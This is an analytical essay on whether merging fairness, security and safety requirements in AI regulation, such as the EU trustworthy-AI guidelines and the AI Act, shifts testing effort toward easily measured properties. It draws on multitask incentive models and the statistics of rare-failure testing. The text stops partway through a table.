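# When AI regulation puts fairness, security and safety in one compliance category

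## Fairness, security and safety, and how they came to share one label

Rules for artificial intelligence usually require a system to treat people fairly, withstand attacks and avoid causing accidents. Lawmakers and standards bodies often group these requirements under one name, most commonly "trustworthy AI", and let a company show that it meets them all through one procedure. Some of the requirements are much easier to check than others, so a company might check the easy ones thoroughly and neglect failures that are rare and enormous. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and answering it first requires some definitions.

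### Three properties and the evidence for each

In a hypothetical example, an AI system listens to emergency calls and ranks them so that dispatchers send ambulances to the most urgent callers first. The figures for this system are also invented.

Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people. To test for it, a tester collects past calls in which the caller really was close to death, splits them by a trait such as whether the caller had a foreign accent, and counts how often the system ranked calls in each group too low. Suppose it ranked 80 of 2,000 calls too low in one group (4.0%) and 84 of 2,000 in the other (4.2%). The gap is well within the margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the tester has found no sign of unfairness. People can argue at length about which rates should match and which differences are justified, but once they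 have settled that, they can test for fairness using group statistics from a few thousand ordinary calls.

Security is a system's resistance to people who deliberately attack, steal or manipulate it. Ordinary calls reveal almost nothing about the security of a call-ranking system, because ordinary callers aren't trying to fool it. Testers have to act as attackers and, for example, look for a phrase that sends a sprained ankle to the top of the queue, flood the line with synthetic voices, or slip mislabelled recordings into the training data. A system with excellent fairness statistics may fail on the first attempt. If it withstands the attack, the testers have learned about attackers with that much skill and time, but little about better ones.

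Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by a system's failure or behaviour, whether or not anyone attacks it. Some safety failures are also easy to count. A system that ranks one in five heart attacks too low is unsafe, even if it is fair because the rate is the same for every group. Catastrophic failures, which are rare and cause very large or irreversible harm, are harder to measure. For example, after a gas leak at a chemical plant, four hundred people might ring within ten minutes to report a mild cough. A system that has only handled ordinary evenings might treat the calls as repeats of one trivial complaint and rank them all last. This would be a failure of safety but not of security or fairness, because nobody attacked the system and it served every group equally badly.

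Plain testing can do little here. A statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because that is roughly where (1 − *p*)^*n* drops to 0.05. So even if none of the 4,000 calls used to answer the fairness question ended in catastrophe, they would only put the rate of catastrophe below about 1 in 1,300. A control room that takes 30,000 such calls a year could still have some 22 catastrophes a year. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million calls without a failure, or a hundred years of traffic. Even these figures are optimistic, because calls during a disaster arrive together and are far from independent.

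Confidence about rare events therefore has to come largely from argument about what could go wrong, why the design would prevent it, and what happens if the design fails anyway. For example, the software might give dispatchers an unranked list whenever call volume triples, and engineers can test that one mechanism thoroughly. Assurance is the general term for evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system has a stated property. It covers only that property, so the ambulance service may have good assurance that its software is fair but none about how it handles gas leaks.

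Fairness, security and safety overlap. If the system missed 1% of dying callers overall and 6% of those with an accent, that would be unfair, and for the second group it would also be unsafe. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which made the common label popular, warned in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) that tampering with data can lead to "discrimination, erroneous decisions, or even physical harm". One fault can damage all three properties, which is probably the best reason to handle them together.

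However, the researchers who study fairness, security and safety mostly work separately. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, gathered 3,555 research papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety groups, and had a language model score how far each paper dealt with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged from it. Their categories of ethics and safety do not exactly match fairness and safety as defined above, and they did not survey computer security as a separate field. They also found shared concerns, such as transparency and reproducibility. Still, a regulator who writes one procedure for all three properties is combining methods that few researchers have tried to combine.

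### The 2019 guidelines

The European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group in June 2018, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. Smuha, who coordinated the group, writes in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that the Commission wanted guidelines developers could use, not just another list of principles, and wanted them in nine months. The group published its draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019.

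Part of the label's appeal was commercial. In the draft, the High-Level Expert Group hoped for "a unique brand of AI" and argued that people would adopt AI only if they trusted it. One member, the Mainz philosopher Thomas Metzinger, later told the German university magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that the reasoning was that if nobody could trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds, trustworthy technology might become Europe's selling point. He thought the basic idea was exactly right. Such a brand needs a single word, and would have been harder to build around ten separate test results.

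Under the final guidelines, as the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises them, AI is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. From four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) the group derived seven requirements:

- human oversight, and respect for people's ability to make their own decisions
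- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and careful handling of data
- transparency
- fairness, including diversity and the avoidance of discrimination
- the wellbeing of society and the environment
- accountability

The draft listed ten requirements in alphabetical order to stress that all were equally important. Reducing the list to seven changed where fairness, security and safety appear in it.

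| Property | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | "Non-Discrimination", with some questions under "Design for all" | "Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" |
| Security | "Resilience to Attack", one part of "Robustness" | "Resilience to attack and security", one part of "Technical robustness and safety" |
| Safety | "Safety", a requirement of its own | "Fall back plan and general safety", one part of "Technical robustness and safety" |

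In the final text, security and safety share one requirement, while fairness has a separate one and shares only the list and the label with them. The makers of the emergency-call system would deal with accents under one heading, and with both hackers and gas leaks under another.

The group knew that the requirements could conflict. In its draft, it noted that openness about a system can help people misuse it, and that correcting bias can clash with privacy because the tester needs to know who belongs to which group. It advised communicating and documenting such trade-offs. Commenters asked for more, and Smuha traces the final text's section on trade-offs to those requests. Under that section, a system "should not proceed in that form" if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, and some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be balanced against other interests at all. Besides these conflicts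 between the properties themselves, a team with a fixed budget faces a more ordinary one, because the hours it spends on accent statistics are not available for gas leaks.

### Red lines and long-term risks

The best-known quarrel over the guidelines was about what nobody should ever do with AI. Klöver and Fanta write in *No red lines*, a report based on interviews with members, that the group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to define such "red lines". The two held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI that hides the fact that it is AI. Industry representatives then pressed to have the term removed. Industry, including lobby associations, held 26 of the 52 seats. When Metzinger (2019) spoke at the European Parliament that March, his slides read: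 "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more."

A comparison of the two published texts shows less of this than one might expect, because the phrase "red lines" is missing from the December draft as well. The draft lists the same subjects as "critical concerns" and acknowledges that members had not agreed on how concerned they were. The public change was that these subjects moved from the first chapter, on fundamental rights and ethical purpose, to a closing section of examples in the final text, next to the benefits of AI.

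The draft's subsection on longer-term risk, which the High-Level Expert Group itself called "highly controversial", covered artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and AI that improves itself without supervision. The group wrote that such scenarios might be very improbable yet extremely harmful, and it wanted money spent on understanding "unknown unknowns" and "black swans". In a footnote it defined a black swan as an event so rare that it may never have been observed, so no scientific method can compute its probability. The members were thinking of speculative future machines, but their reasoning applies equally to the gas leak. The final version moved the examples to a footnote. According to that footnote, which Klöver and Fanta quote, some members take the examples seriously and "many others consider this unrealistic".

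The evidence that industry did this too is weaker. Klöver and Fanta name two members who threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. Both were academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Smuha recalls that the argument lasted until the final hour of the final meeting, and that the two sides often did not match the stakeholder groups. Against the general charge of industry control, she argues that the group adopted the text by consensus, so no faction could impose its views, and that any member could have written a dissenting opinion, but none did, including Metzinger. This is a fair point, though Smuha helped to run the process, and consensus also lets a determined minority keep things out. Both disputes ended with something left out or softened. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) attributes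 the revision to the public consultation and meetings with member states, and reports that stakeholders welcomed the practical character of the result.

Metzinger signed the guidelines and then attacked them in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reprints parts of his article. He called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud", though still the best in the world on their subject. He also called them "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and said they ignored long-term risks. Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages left out of the final version, shared his disappointment in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

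Metzinger also objected to the label "trustworthy AI". He called it "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy, and an unscrupulous company with good, robust AI will do wrong more effectively. Smuha replies that the revised text addresses this by applying trust to the whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines. That answers his objection to the wording, but his example also shows that a system can fully have one of the listed qualities while lacking another, and a single adjective does not show which one is missing.

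### From guidelines to questionnaire

The last chapter of the guidelines turns the requirements into questions for developers to ask themselves. The draft version of this list asks, in nearly the same words each time, how each measure of fairness, form of accuracy, aspect of reliability and form of safety is "measured and assured". The ambulance team can answer the fairness question with its two percentages. The safety question is worded almost identically and calls for the same kind of answer, although the group had written a few pages earlier that no number can be computed for the rarest events.

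The High-Level Expert Group warned that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes" and that nobody should use its assessment list on its own. Smuha reports that members had wanted to test the list on real cases before releasing it but ran out of time, so the Commission ran a pilot with companies and public bodies in the second half of 2019. This led in July 2020 to the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which the Commission presents as a checklist for self-assessment. Developers use it voluntarily.

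The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used the same term for its AI principles in May 2019, and 42 countries adopted them. In 2024 the EU turned many of the guidelines' concerns into binding law with its AI Act.

Practice looks patchy. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK, using the seven requirements as a framework. They describe methods that work for single properties, heavy reliance on questionnaires filled in by hand, and no established way to evaluate those properties together. Six of the fifteen complained that nobody tests systematically for bias. The sample is small and was recruited through the researchers' own contacts, but the findings are a reason not to assume that fairness gets tested just because it is easy to test.

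It also shows why the question has to be comparative. When one procedure covers fairness, security and safety, do developers test different things, or test them less deeply, than they would under a separate rule for each? Suppose the ambulance service never looks into gas leaks while working through a combined checklist. It might have ignored them under a dedicated safety rule too, in which case the merger is not to blame. Thin safety testing under a merged rule therefore has to be compared with safety testing in places where regulators kept the properties apart.

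## Why testing effort could move to the easiest property

Suppose a developer has one test team and one checklist that covers both group differences and rare disasters. Economists have modelled situations like this, in which one worker has several tasks and whoever sets the rewards can measure some of them better than others. Under certain conditions, the worker shifts effort towards the tasks that are easier to measure.

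### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a controversy over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The opponents preferred a fixed salary, and in the model they can be right. If a teacher can spend each hour equally well on either kind of skill, and nobody can measure the skills the test leaves out, the best contract may not reward test scores, even if the scores are perfectly accurate.

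In AI regulation, the regulator is in the employer's position and the developer's test team is in the teacher's. Like an employer, the regulator sets rewards, because it decides which companies may sell a product and which to fine, though it doesn't pay for the testing.

Call the team's effort on fairness testing t₁ and its effort on safety testing t₂, and let b₁ and b₂ be the reward for each unit of effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for many kinds of cost. A simple one is enough to show the effect:

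cost = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + k·t₁·t₂

The squared terms make each extra hour on a task more costly than the last. The number k, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If it is positive, work on one task makes work on the other more expensive. The team chooses the efforts that maximise b₁·t₁ + b₂·t₂ minus the cost. At that point the last bit of effort on each task costs exactly what it earns, so b₁ = t₁ + k·t₂ and b₂ = t₂ + k·t₁. Solving the two equations gives:

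t₁ = (b₁ − k·b₂)/(1 − k²)

t₂ = (b₂ − k·b₁)/(1 − k²)

With k = 0.5 and both rewards equal to 1, the team puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. If an auditor starts asking for fairness statistics and the fairness reward, b₁, rises to 1.5, fairness effort doubles to 1.33. Safety effort halves to 0.33, although the reward for safety hasn't changed. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so a manager who counted hours would conclude that the company was testing more than before. If b₁ reaches 2, safety effort falls to zero.

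Other values of k give very different results.

| k | Efforts when b₁ = 1 (fairness, safety) | Efforts when b₁ = 1.5 (fairness, safety) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67, 0.67 | 1.33, 0.33 |
| 0 | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1 |
| −0.5 | 2, 2 | 2.67, 2.33 |

A positive k describes a team with a fixed staff, a fixed computing budget and a release date. When k is zero, the company has two teams with separate budgets, and extra demand for fairness statistics doesn't affect safety testing. A negative k means that work on one property makes work on the other easier. To compare accents, for example, the ambulance service's engineers have to collect old recordings, find out which callers were dying, and build software that replays the calls. Replaying four hundred calls about mild coughs in ten minutes then takes little extra work. A real company's k depends on how it staffs and budgets its testing, and can't be worked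 out from the model.

If k is positive, one remedy is to weaken the reward for the easy task. Suppose the regulator can measure fairness work perfectly and safety work not at all, and the team does some of both unprompted. With the cost function above, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives B₁ − k·B₂ as the best extra reward for a unit of fairness work, where B₁ is the public value of that unit and B₂ is the public value of a unit of safety work. If the two are equally valuable and k is 0.5, the regulator should reward fairness work at half its value. If safety work is worth twice as much, the extra reward should be zero. This remedy is unattractive because few people would want a regulator to go easy on discrimination so that engineers have time for gas leaks.

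The other remedy is to give the tasks to different people. In a version of the model with two identical workers, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the employer should give all the hardest-to-measure tasks to one and all the easiest to the other. The worker with the hard-to-measure tasks gets weaker incentives and a lighter load. They also mention a related model by John Minahan, in which the employer can reward only the sum of a worker's results and it is again better not to mix easy and hard tasks. A single label such as "trustworthy AI" comes close to rewarding only the sum if customers see only the label. Holmstrom and Milgrom admit that their own version exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up work. For example, an employer can't make one bricklayer responsible for speed and another for care when building a wall requires both.

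However, these results are about separating workers, not rules. If a company has the same five engineers handle two laws instead of one, k doesn't change. On this account, separate rules help only if they cause the company to set up separate teams or budgets, or if they raise the reward for safety work itself.

### What the evidence costs

The size of the reward depends partly on how much a team can prove with a week's work. Suppose a hiring tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, a ratio of 0.8. New York City's bias audits report this kind of ratio. The testers want only a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true rates are equal, and an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large if it exists.

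With n people in each group, the observed gap has a standard error of √((0.24 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.70)/n), or √(0.3924/n). The 5% limit on false alarms means that testers raise the alarm when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen four times out of five, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 standard errors in total. Setting the true gap of 0.06 equal to 2.80 × √(0.3924/n) gives n = 2.80² × 0.3924/0.06², which is about 855 people per group, or 1,710 altogether. A large employer may already have that many applications on file.

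For rare failures, the 3/n rule of thumb approximates a formula that NASA engineers Butler and Finelli apply to aircraft computers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 95% and p to one in a million gives n = ln 0.05/ln 0.999999, or just under 3 million failure-free runs, about 1,750 times the hiring sample.

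Even this comparison understates the testing that safety needs, because the hiring figure is large enough to give the test an 80% chance of succeeding, while the 3 million figure makes no such allowance. To have an 80% chance of completing 3 million runs without a failure, a system needs a true failure rate of about one in 13 million. If it fails once and nobody changes it, the testers need about 4.7 million runs in total to support the same claim. Usually, though, somebody repairs the system after a failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers can regain high confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

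Aviation has stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They think this is not unreasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure from a single system over 30 years. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, seeing one failure in testing would take an average of 1.14 million years on one machine, or 114 years on ten thousand. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They show that someone who has watched a program run for t hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give even odds that it will run for another t hours, so they would need to have seen a billion hours without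 failure to give even odds on a billion more.

Engineers have tried to get around this by finding and fixing faults, but the common faults surface first and the rest take longer to appear. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, at least two of the three would fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli recount that when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs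 are hard for every team, so three programs might all misread the same four hundred mild coughs.

A good track record helps less than people might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded on its first ten projects, and there is no other reason to trust it, the eleventh still has a one in twelve chance of falling short.

Faster testing is more promising. Butler and Finelli found that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run an input in a tenth of a second, they could check even the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 months. They set such systems aside because their subject was software that responds in real time, but some AI systems do work this slowly, and computing has become far cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible.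 The remaining doubt is whether the simulation is realistic and whether the test correctly identifies right answers. For example, if nobody included a gas leak in the simulation, the ambulance service could simulate three million evenings without learning how its system handles one.

The remaining option is to design the system so that it relies less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The plant therefore needs other protection, and the weaker claim about the software needs only about 30,000 failure-free trials to support it. This makes safety evidence practical to gather, but much of that evidence is now an argument about how the parts of the plant protect one another, which takes an outsider more skill to judge than a ratio takes to read.

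Certifiers have often accepted other evidence in place of measured reliability. The draft avionics guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini examined in 1993 set no numerical targets for software errors, because no available method could verify them with enough confidence. The guidelines relied on good practice and documentation, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell "far short of providing the assurance needed". In 2011 they recalled that some readers had called their description a caricature, while others had used their arguments to defend the guidelines, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate the number, certifiers are right to manage without it. This defence has some merit, since asking for impossible evidence encourages self-deception. But Littlewood and Strigini would rather have engineers state how confident they are, even when the answer is embarrassing. They warned against a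 retreat into "compliance-based schemes", which give people little reason to learn whether the recommended practices work.

### Why auditors prefer what leaves a record

An auditor who can't observe safety needs something else to inspect. In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power (1999) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and argues that people expect more from audits than audits can deliver. He also argues that organisations formalise their work so that outsiders can check it, and that the auditors' values can displace the organisation's own, with unintended results.

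Power later proposed a mechanism in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021) to explain why auditing persists and spreads even where it has many critics. According to Power, routinely producing an audit trail, the records from which an outsider can reconstruct what staff did, disposes people to keep producing it.

This could change what a test team works on. An engineer who compares accents leaves a dataset, a script, a chart and a date. An engineer who spends the same afternoon thinking about gas leaks, and concludes that the fallback will probably cope, may leave one email. The accent comparison is much easier to show an auditor, so next year's plan will probably include more work like it.

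The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) observed in *'Improving ratings'* that academic audits in British universities dealt less with the education of students than with the institution's provision for educating them. An auditor of AI safety could similarly check whether a company has a process for making its system safe, rather than whether the system is safe.

Strathern also gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, had originally said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The blog Unintended Consequences quotes this version in *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)*.

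Goodhart's law describes a different failure from the one in the multitask model. In that model, the fairness figures could be accurate, and the harm was that the team spent less time on safety. Under Goodhart's law, the figures themselves become misleading. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave geography students answers to a statewide test of basic skills to improve the teacher's own performance rating. The students' scores no longer measured even the basic skills. A developer could do something similar, perhaps without meaning to, by adjusting a hiring tool until the selection rates match on the audit sample and never checking them on new applicants, in which case fairness would suffer as well as safety.

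Power's thesis has had many critics. Maltby titled a response *There is no such thing as audit society*, but acknowledged the idea's success. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power takes up the criticisms that the original work was too centred on Britain, that it gave no mechanism, and that it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the effect in question. A fair test would also include organisations where auditing might have gone well. Power's later model allows for such cases, because it treats auditing as able to add value as well as destroy it.

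### Reasons to doubt the shift

A company usually has to meet every legal requirement, so it can't make up for an unsafe product by being exceptionally fair. This is a serious objection to the multitask model, in which the team earns a separate reward for every unit of either kind of work. If the law requires one unit of each kind and inspectors can verify both, a company that wants to sell its product does one unit of each, whatever k is.

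The protection weakens if inspectors can verify only the fairness work. The company then does the required unit of fairness testing and chooses how much safety testing to do based on its own motives, such as pride or fear of an accident. If b₂ = 1 represents those motives and k = 0.5, it does 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units of safety testing. It would do a full unit with no fairness requirement, and none with a requirement of two units. Being able to check each requirement therefore matters more than making the requirements cumulative, and a proper check for rare failures is expensive.

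Another reason for doubt is that some work is shared between properties. Call recordings, incident logs and monitoring of a live system can serve more than one property, so a company that has to build them for fairness may find that safety testing takes less work afterwards. A merged rule might also lead developers to consider safety when they otherwise never would have, which would raise b₂ in the model. Both signs of k probably occur in the same project. Early on, the team builds tools that everyone can use, but just before release it runs out of time and has to choose which properties to test. If so, a merged rule would do the most harm in companies that test late.

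One objection is that fairness may not be the easiest property to test. Even after people agree on which rates should match, testing can require large samples. The 855 people per group were enough to detect a gap of six percentage points, but detecting a gap of three, between 27% and 30%, takes about 3,550 per group. If a group makes up 2% of applicants, the employer needs more than 42,000 applicants to find 855 from that group. To detect whether a catastrophic error affects one group twice in a million cases and another once, testers need more than 23 million cases from each group.

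These figures suggest that a common outcome in a large group is easy to audit, whichever property it belongs to. Some safety questions fit this description, such as how often the emergency-call system ranks ordinary heart attacks too low, but some fairness questions involve rare outcomes or small groups. A developer under pressure from auditors might therefore neglect the hard parts of fairness just as much as the hard parts of safety.

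### Three predictions

If the argument for a shift is right, we should expect developers to test most where an outsider can easily check the result, both between properties and within each one. They should have many results on accuracy in ordinary cases and on differences between large groups, but few on small groups or rare disasters. The prediction would fail if developers put a lot of effort into testing for rare failures that no auditor asked about. Outsiders seldom see how much time a company spends on each kind of test, but they can roughly count what companies test from published benchmarks and developers' reports.

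The shift should also be larger under merged rules than under separate ones. Testing this requires comparing developers of similar size whose systems carry similar risks, because companies that face a rule about catastrophe alone may be the ones that were already worried about it. The comparison should also record whether the separate rule led to a separate team, since the multitask model gives no reason to expect much improvement if the same engineers handle both rules. If developers test rare failures just as thinly under a dedicated safety rule, the likelier cause is the resources needed to gather the evidence, and splitting the rules would not fix that.

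Finally, we would expect developers to document the hard properties more than they test them. To check this, a reader can look at whether anyone has tried to break the claims in the safety file. The file's length alone doesn't settle it, because good evidence about rare failures is partly written argument. An ambulance service might record that its engineers tripled the call volume one night and the unranked list appeared within four seconds, or it might write only that it maintains a procedure for periods of exceptional demand. The prediction holds if its safety file contains mostly statements of the second kind while its fairness file contains mostly test results.

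## The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts fairness, security and safety under one set of requirements, which covers products as different as recruitment software and medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and some fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the new wording. Providers don't have to meet the high-risk requirements until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet observe how they divide their testing. For now, the best evidence is the Act's text and what it would take to satisfy each part.

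### Which systems are high-risk

Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under Article 6, an AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, list the eight areas in Annex III of the Commission's draft, which the final law kept:

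- biometric identification and categorisation
- critical infrastructure
- education and training
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democracy

Annex III names particular uses within these areas, including filtering job applications, acting as a safety component in the supply of gas, and ranking emergency calls. The ambulance service's software would therefore be high-risk.

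A provider can avoid the requirements by concluding that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it excludes a tool that scores job applicants but may still cover some infrastructure software.

Cars, trains and aircraft come under Section B of Annex I. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe the laws in that section as an older type, with more detailed requirements and a stronger role for public bodies. Articles 9 to 15, the core of the high-risk regime, don't apply directly to AI in these products. Instead, the EU plans to write corresponding requirements into each sector's own law, so some of the industries with the most experience of catastrophic accidents keep their own procedures. The 2026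 amendment moved machinery into this group (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

The amendment also narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar ends doesn't count. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old definition risked covering more systems than the dangers justified.

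For products that remain in Section A, the new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit particular requirements where a product law already protects health, safety or fundamental rights equally well, as long as overall protection doesn't fall. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Since the product laws are mostly about health and safety, it will probably find more equivalents for safety duties than for fairness duties. A maker of medical devices might then prove safety under medical-device law and use the AI Act mainly for its other requirements, which would partly undo the grouping of fairness, security and safety in one compliance category.

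The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and postponed the main deadlines. The requirements will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Orrick adds that Annex III systems on the market by their deadline are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them later, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up supervision.

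### What Articles 9 to 15 require

**Article 9** requires a risk management system covering fairness, security and safety. Throughout the AI system's life, the provider must identify and estimate known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and take measures against them. It must also consider foreseeable misuse and what it learns after the sale.

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a rare disaster counts in principle. However, the expert group uses "black swan" to mean an event that perhaps nobody has ever observed, and it would be hard to call such an event "reasonably foreseeable". The article also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

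Before sale, the provider has to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Act doesn't specify the metrics or thresholds, so the provider chooses ones that suit the system's purpose. The remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the Act doesn't set a figure for that either.

Article 10, on data, comes closest to a fairness requirement. The provider must examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, harm fundamental rights or affect people's health and safety, and must take appropriate measures against any it finds. The article sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't specify which rates to compare.

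The data must also be "sufficiently representative", which may suit fairness better than safety. A representative sample of calls to an ambulance service would include many callers with foreign accents but probably no calls about a gas leak. To study gas leaks, engineers need a sample in which disasters are far more common than they are in reality. Article 10 requires providers to identify gaps in their data, but only those that prevent compliance with the Act.

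**Article 11** requires technical documentation showing that the system meets all the other requirements. In the 2021 draft, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius summarise it, the file had to contain test logs, test reports, detailed information on how the system performed for particular groups, and the provider's decisions about trade-offs. Readers could use the record of those decisions to check whether a company gave up one kind of testing for another. Since the 2026 amendment, firms with fewer than 750 employees have been able to use a simplified form if they also stay within financial limits.

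**Article 12** requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep any of these logs they control for at least six months. Logs are probably most useful for safety, because investigators can use them to reconstruct a failure, but an analyst could also use them to compare how the system treats different groups. Neither article specifies a performance test.

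**Article 13** requires the provider to give deployers instructions that describe the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to expect, and any foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate".

**Article 14** requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state, and they must be aware of the tendency to rely too much on machines. This requirement also serves fairness, security and safety, though it is probably most important for safety. It includes the closest thing to a numerical threshold in the seven articles, a rule that two qualified people must separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems, with exceptions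 for police and border authorities. The article doesn't require testing whether overseers notice errors.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be as resilient as possible to faults and errors, which may involve backups. They must also resist attackers who poison their training data or craft inputs to mislead them. If a system continues to learn after sale, the provider must limit the risk that the system's own biased outputs will distort what it learns. Article 15 therefore covers safety, security and one part of fairness together. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.

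Article 15 requires providers to publish both a level and the metric behind it only for accuracy. The seven articles don't mention selection-rate ratios or gaps in error rates, which complicates the prediction that a merged rule will favour fairness. A provider that did only what the text most plainly requires would measure ordinary accuracy and produce extensive documentation, but might neglect both small groups and rare disasters.

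### Where the Act combines the properties

Articles 9, 13 and 14 each use the phrase "health, safety or fundamental rights" and give the provider a single duty covering all three. Article 9 still makes it hard to offset a system's safety risks with its fairness, because the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable for "each hazard" as well as overall.

The Act also calls for providers to achieve "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the requirements, but it doesn't specify how much effort each hazard deserves. The instruction to judge hazards separately helps only with hazards the provider has listed.

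The combination is more striking in Article 3(49), which defines the "serious incidents" that providers must report. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

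One unlawful rejection of a job applicant could therefore fall into the same category as an explosion. Of the four items, only the breach of rights has no explicit severity threshold. If providers report every such breach, rights cases could far outnumber disasters in the statistics, and a simple count of serious incidents would be a poor measure of catastrophic failure.

The Act does set different deadlines for reporting these incidents. As adopted in 2024, it gave providers up to two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for most other incidents. Legislators were evidently able to treat urgent cases differently within a single law.

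### A CV screener and a gas valve

Two hypothetical systems show how much the evidence can differ under the same articles. One reads CVs and recommends applicants for interview. The other monitors pressure in a gas network and closes a valve when a surge could burst a pipe. Both would be high-risk under Annex III.

| Article | CV screener | Gas valve controller |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | How often it rejects qualified applicants, and from which groups | How often it misses a surge, closes the valve needlessly or fails together with its backup |
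| 10, data | Past applications for similar jobs | Pressure records, plus simulated surges because real ones are scarce |
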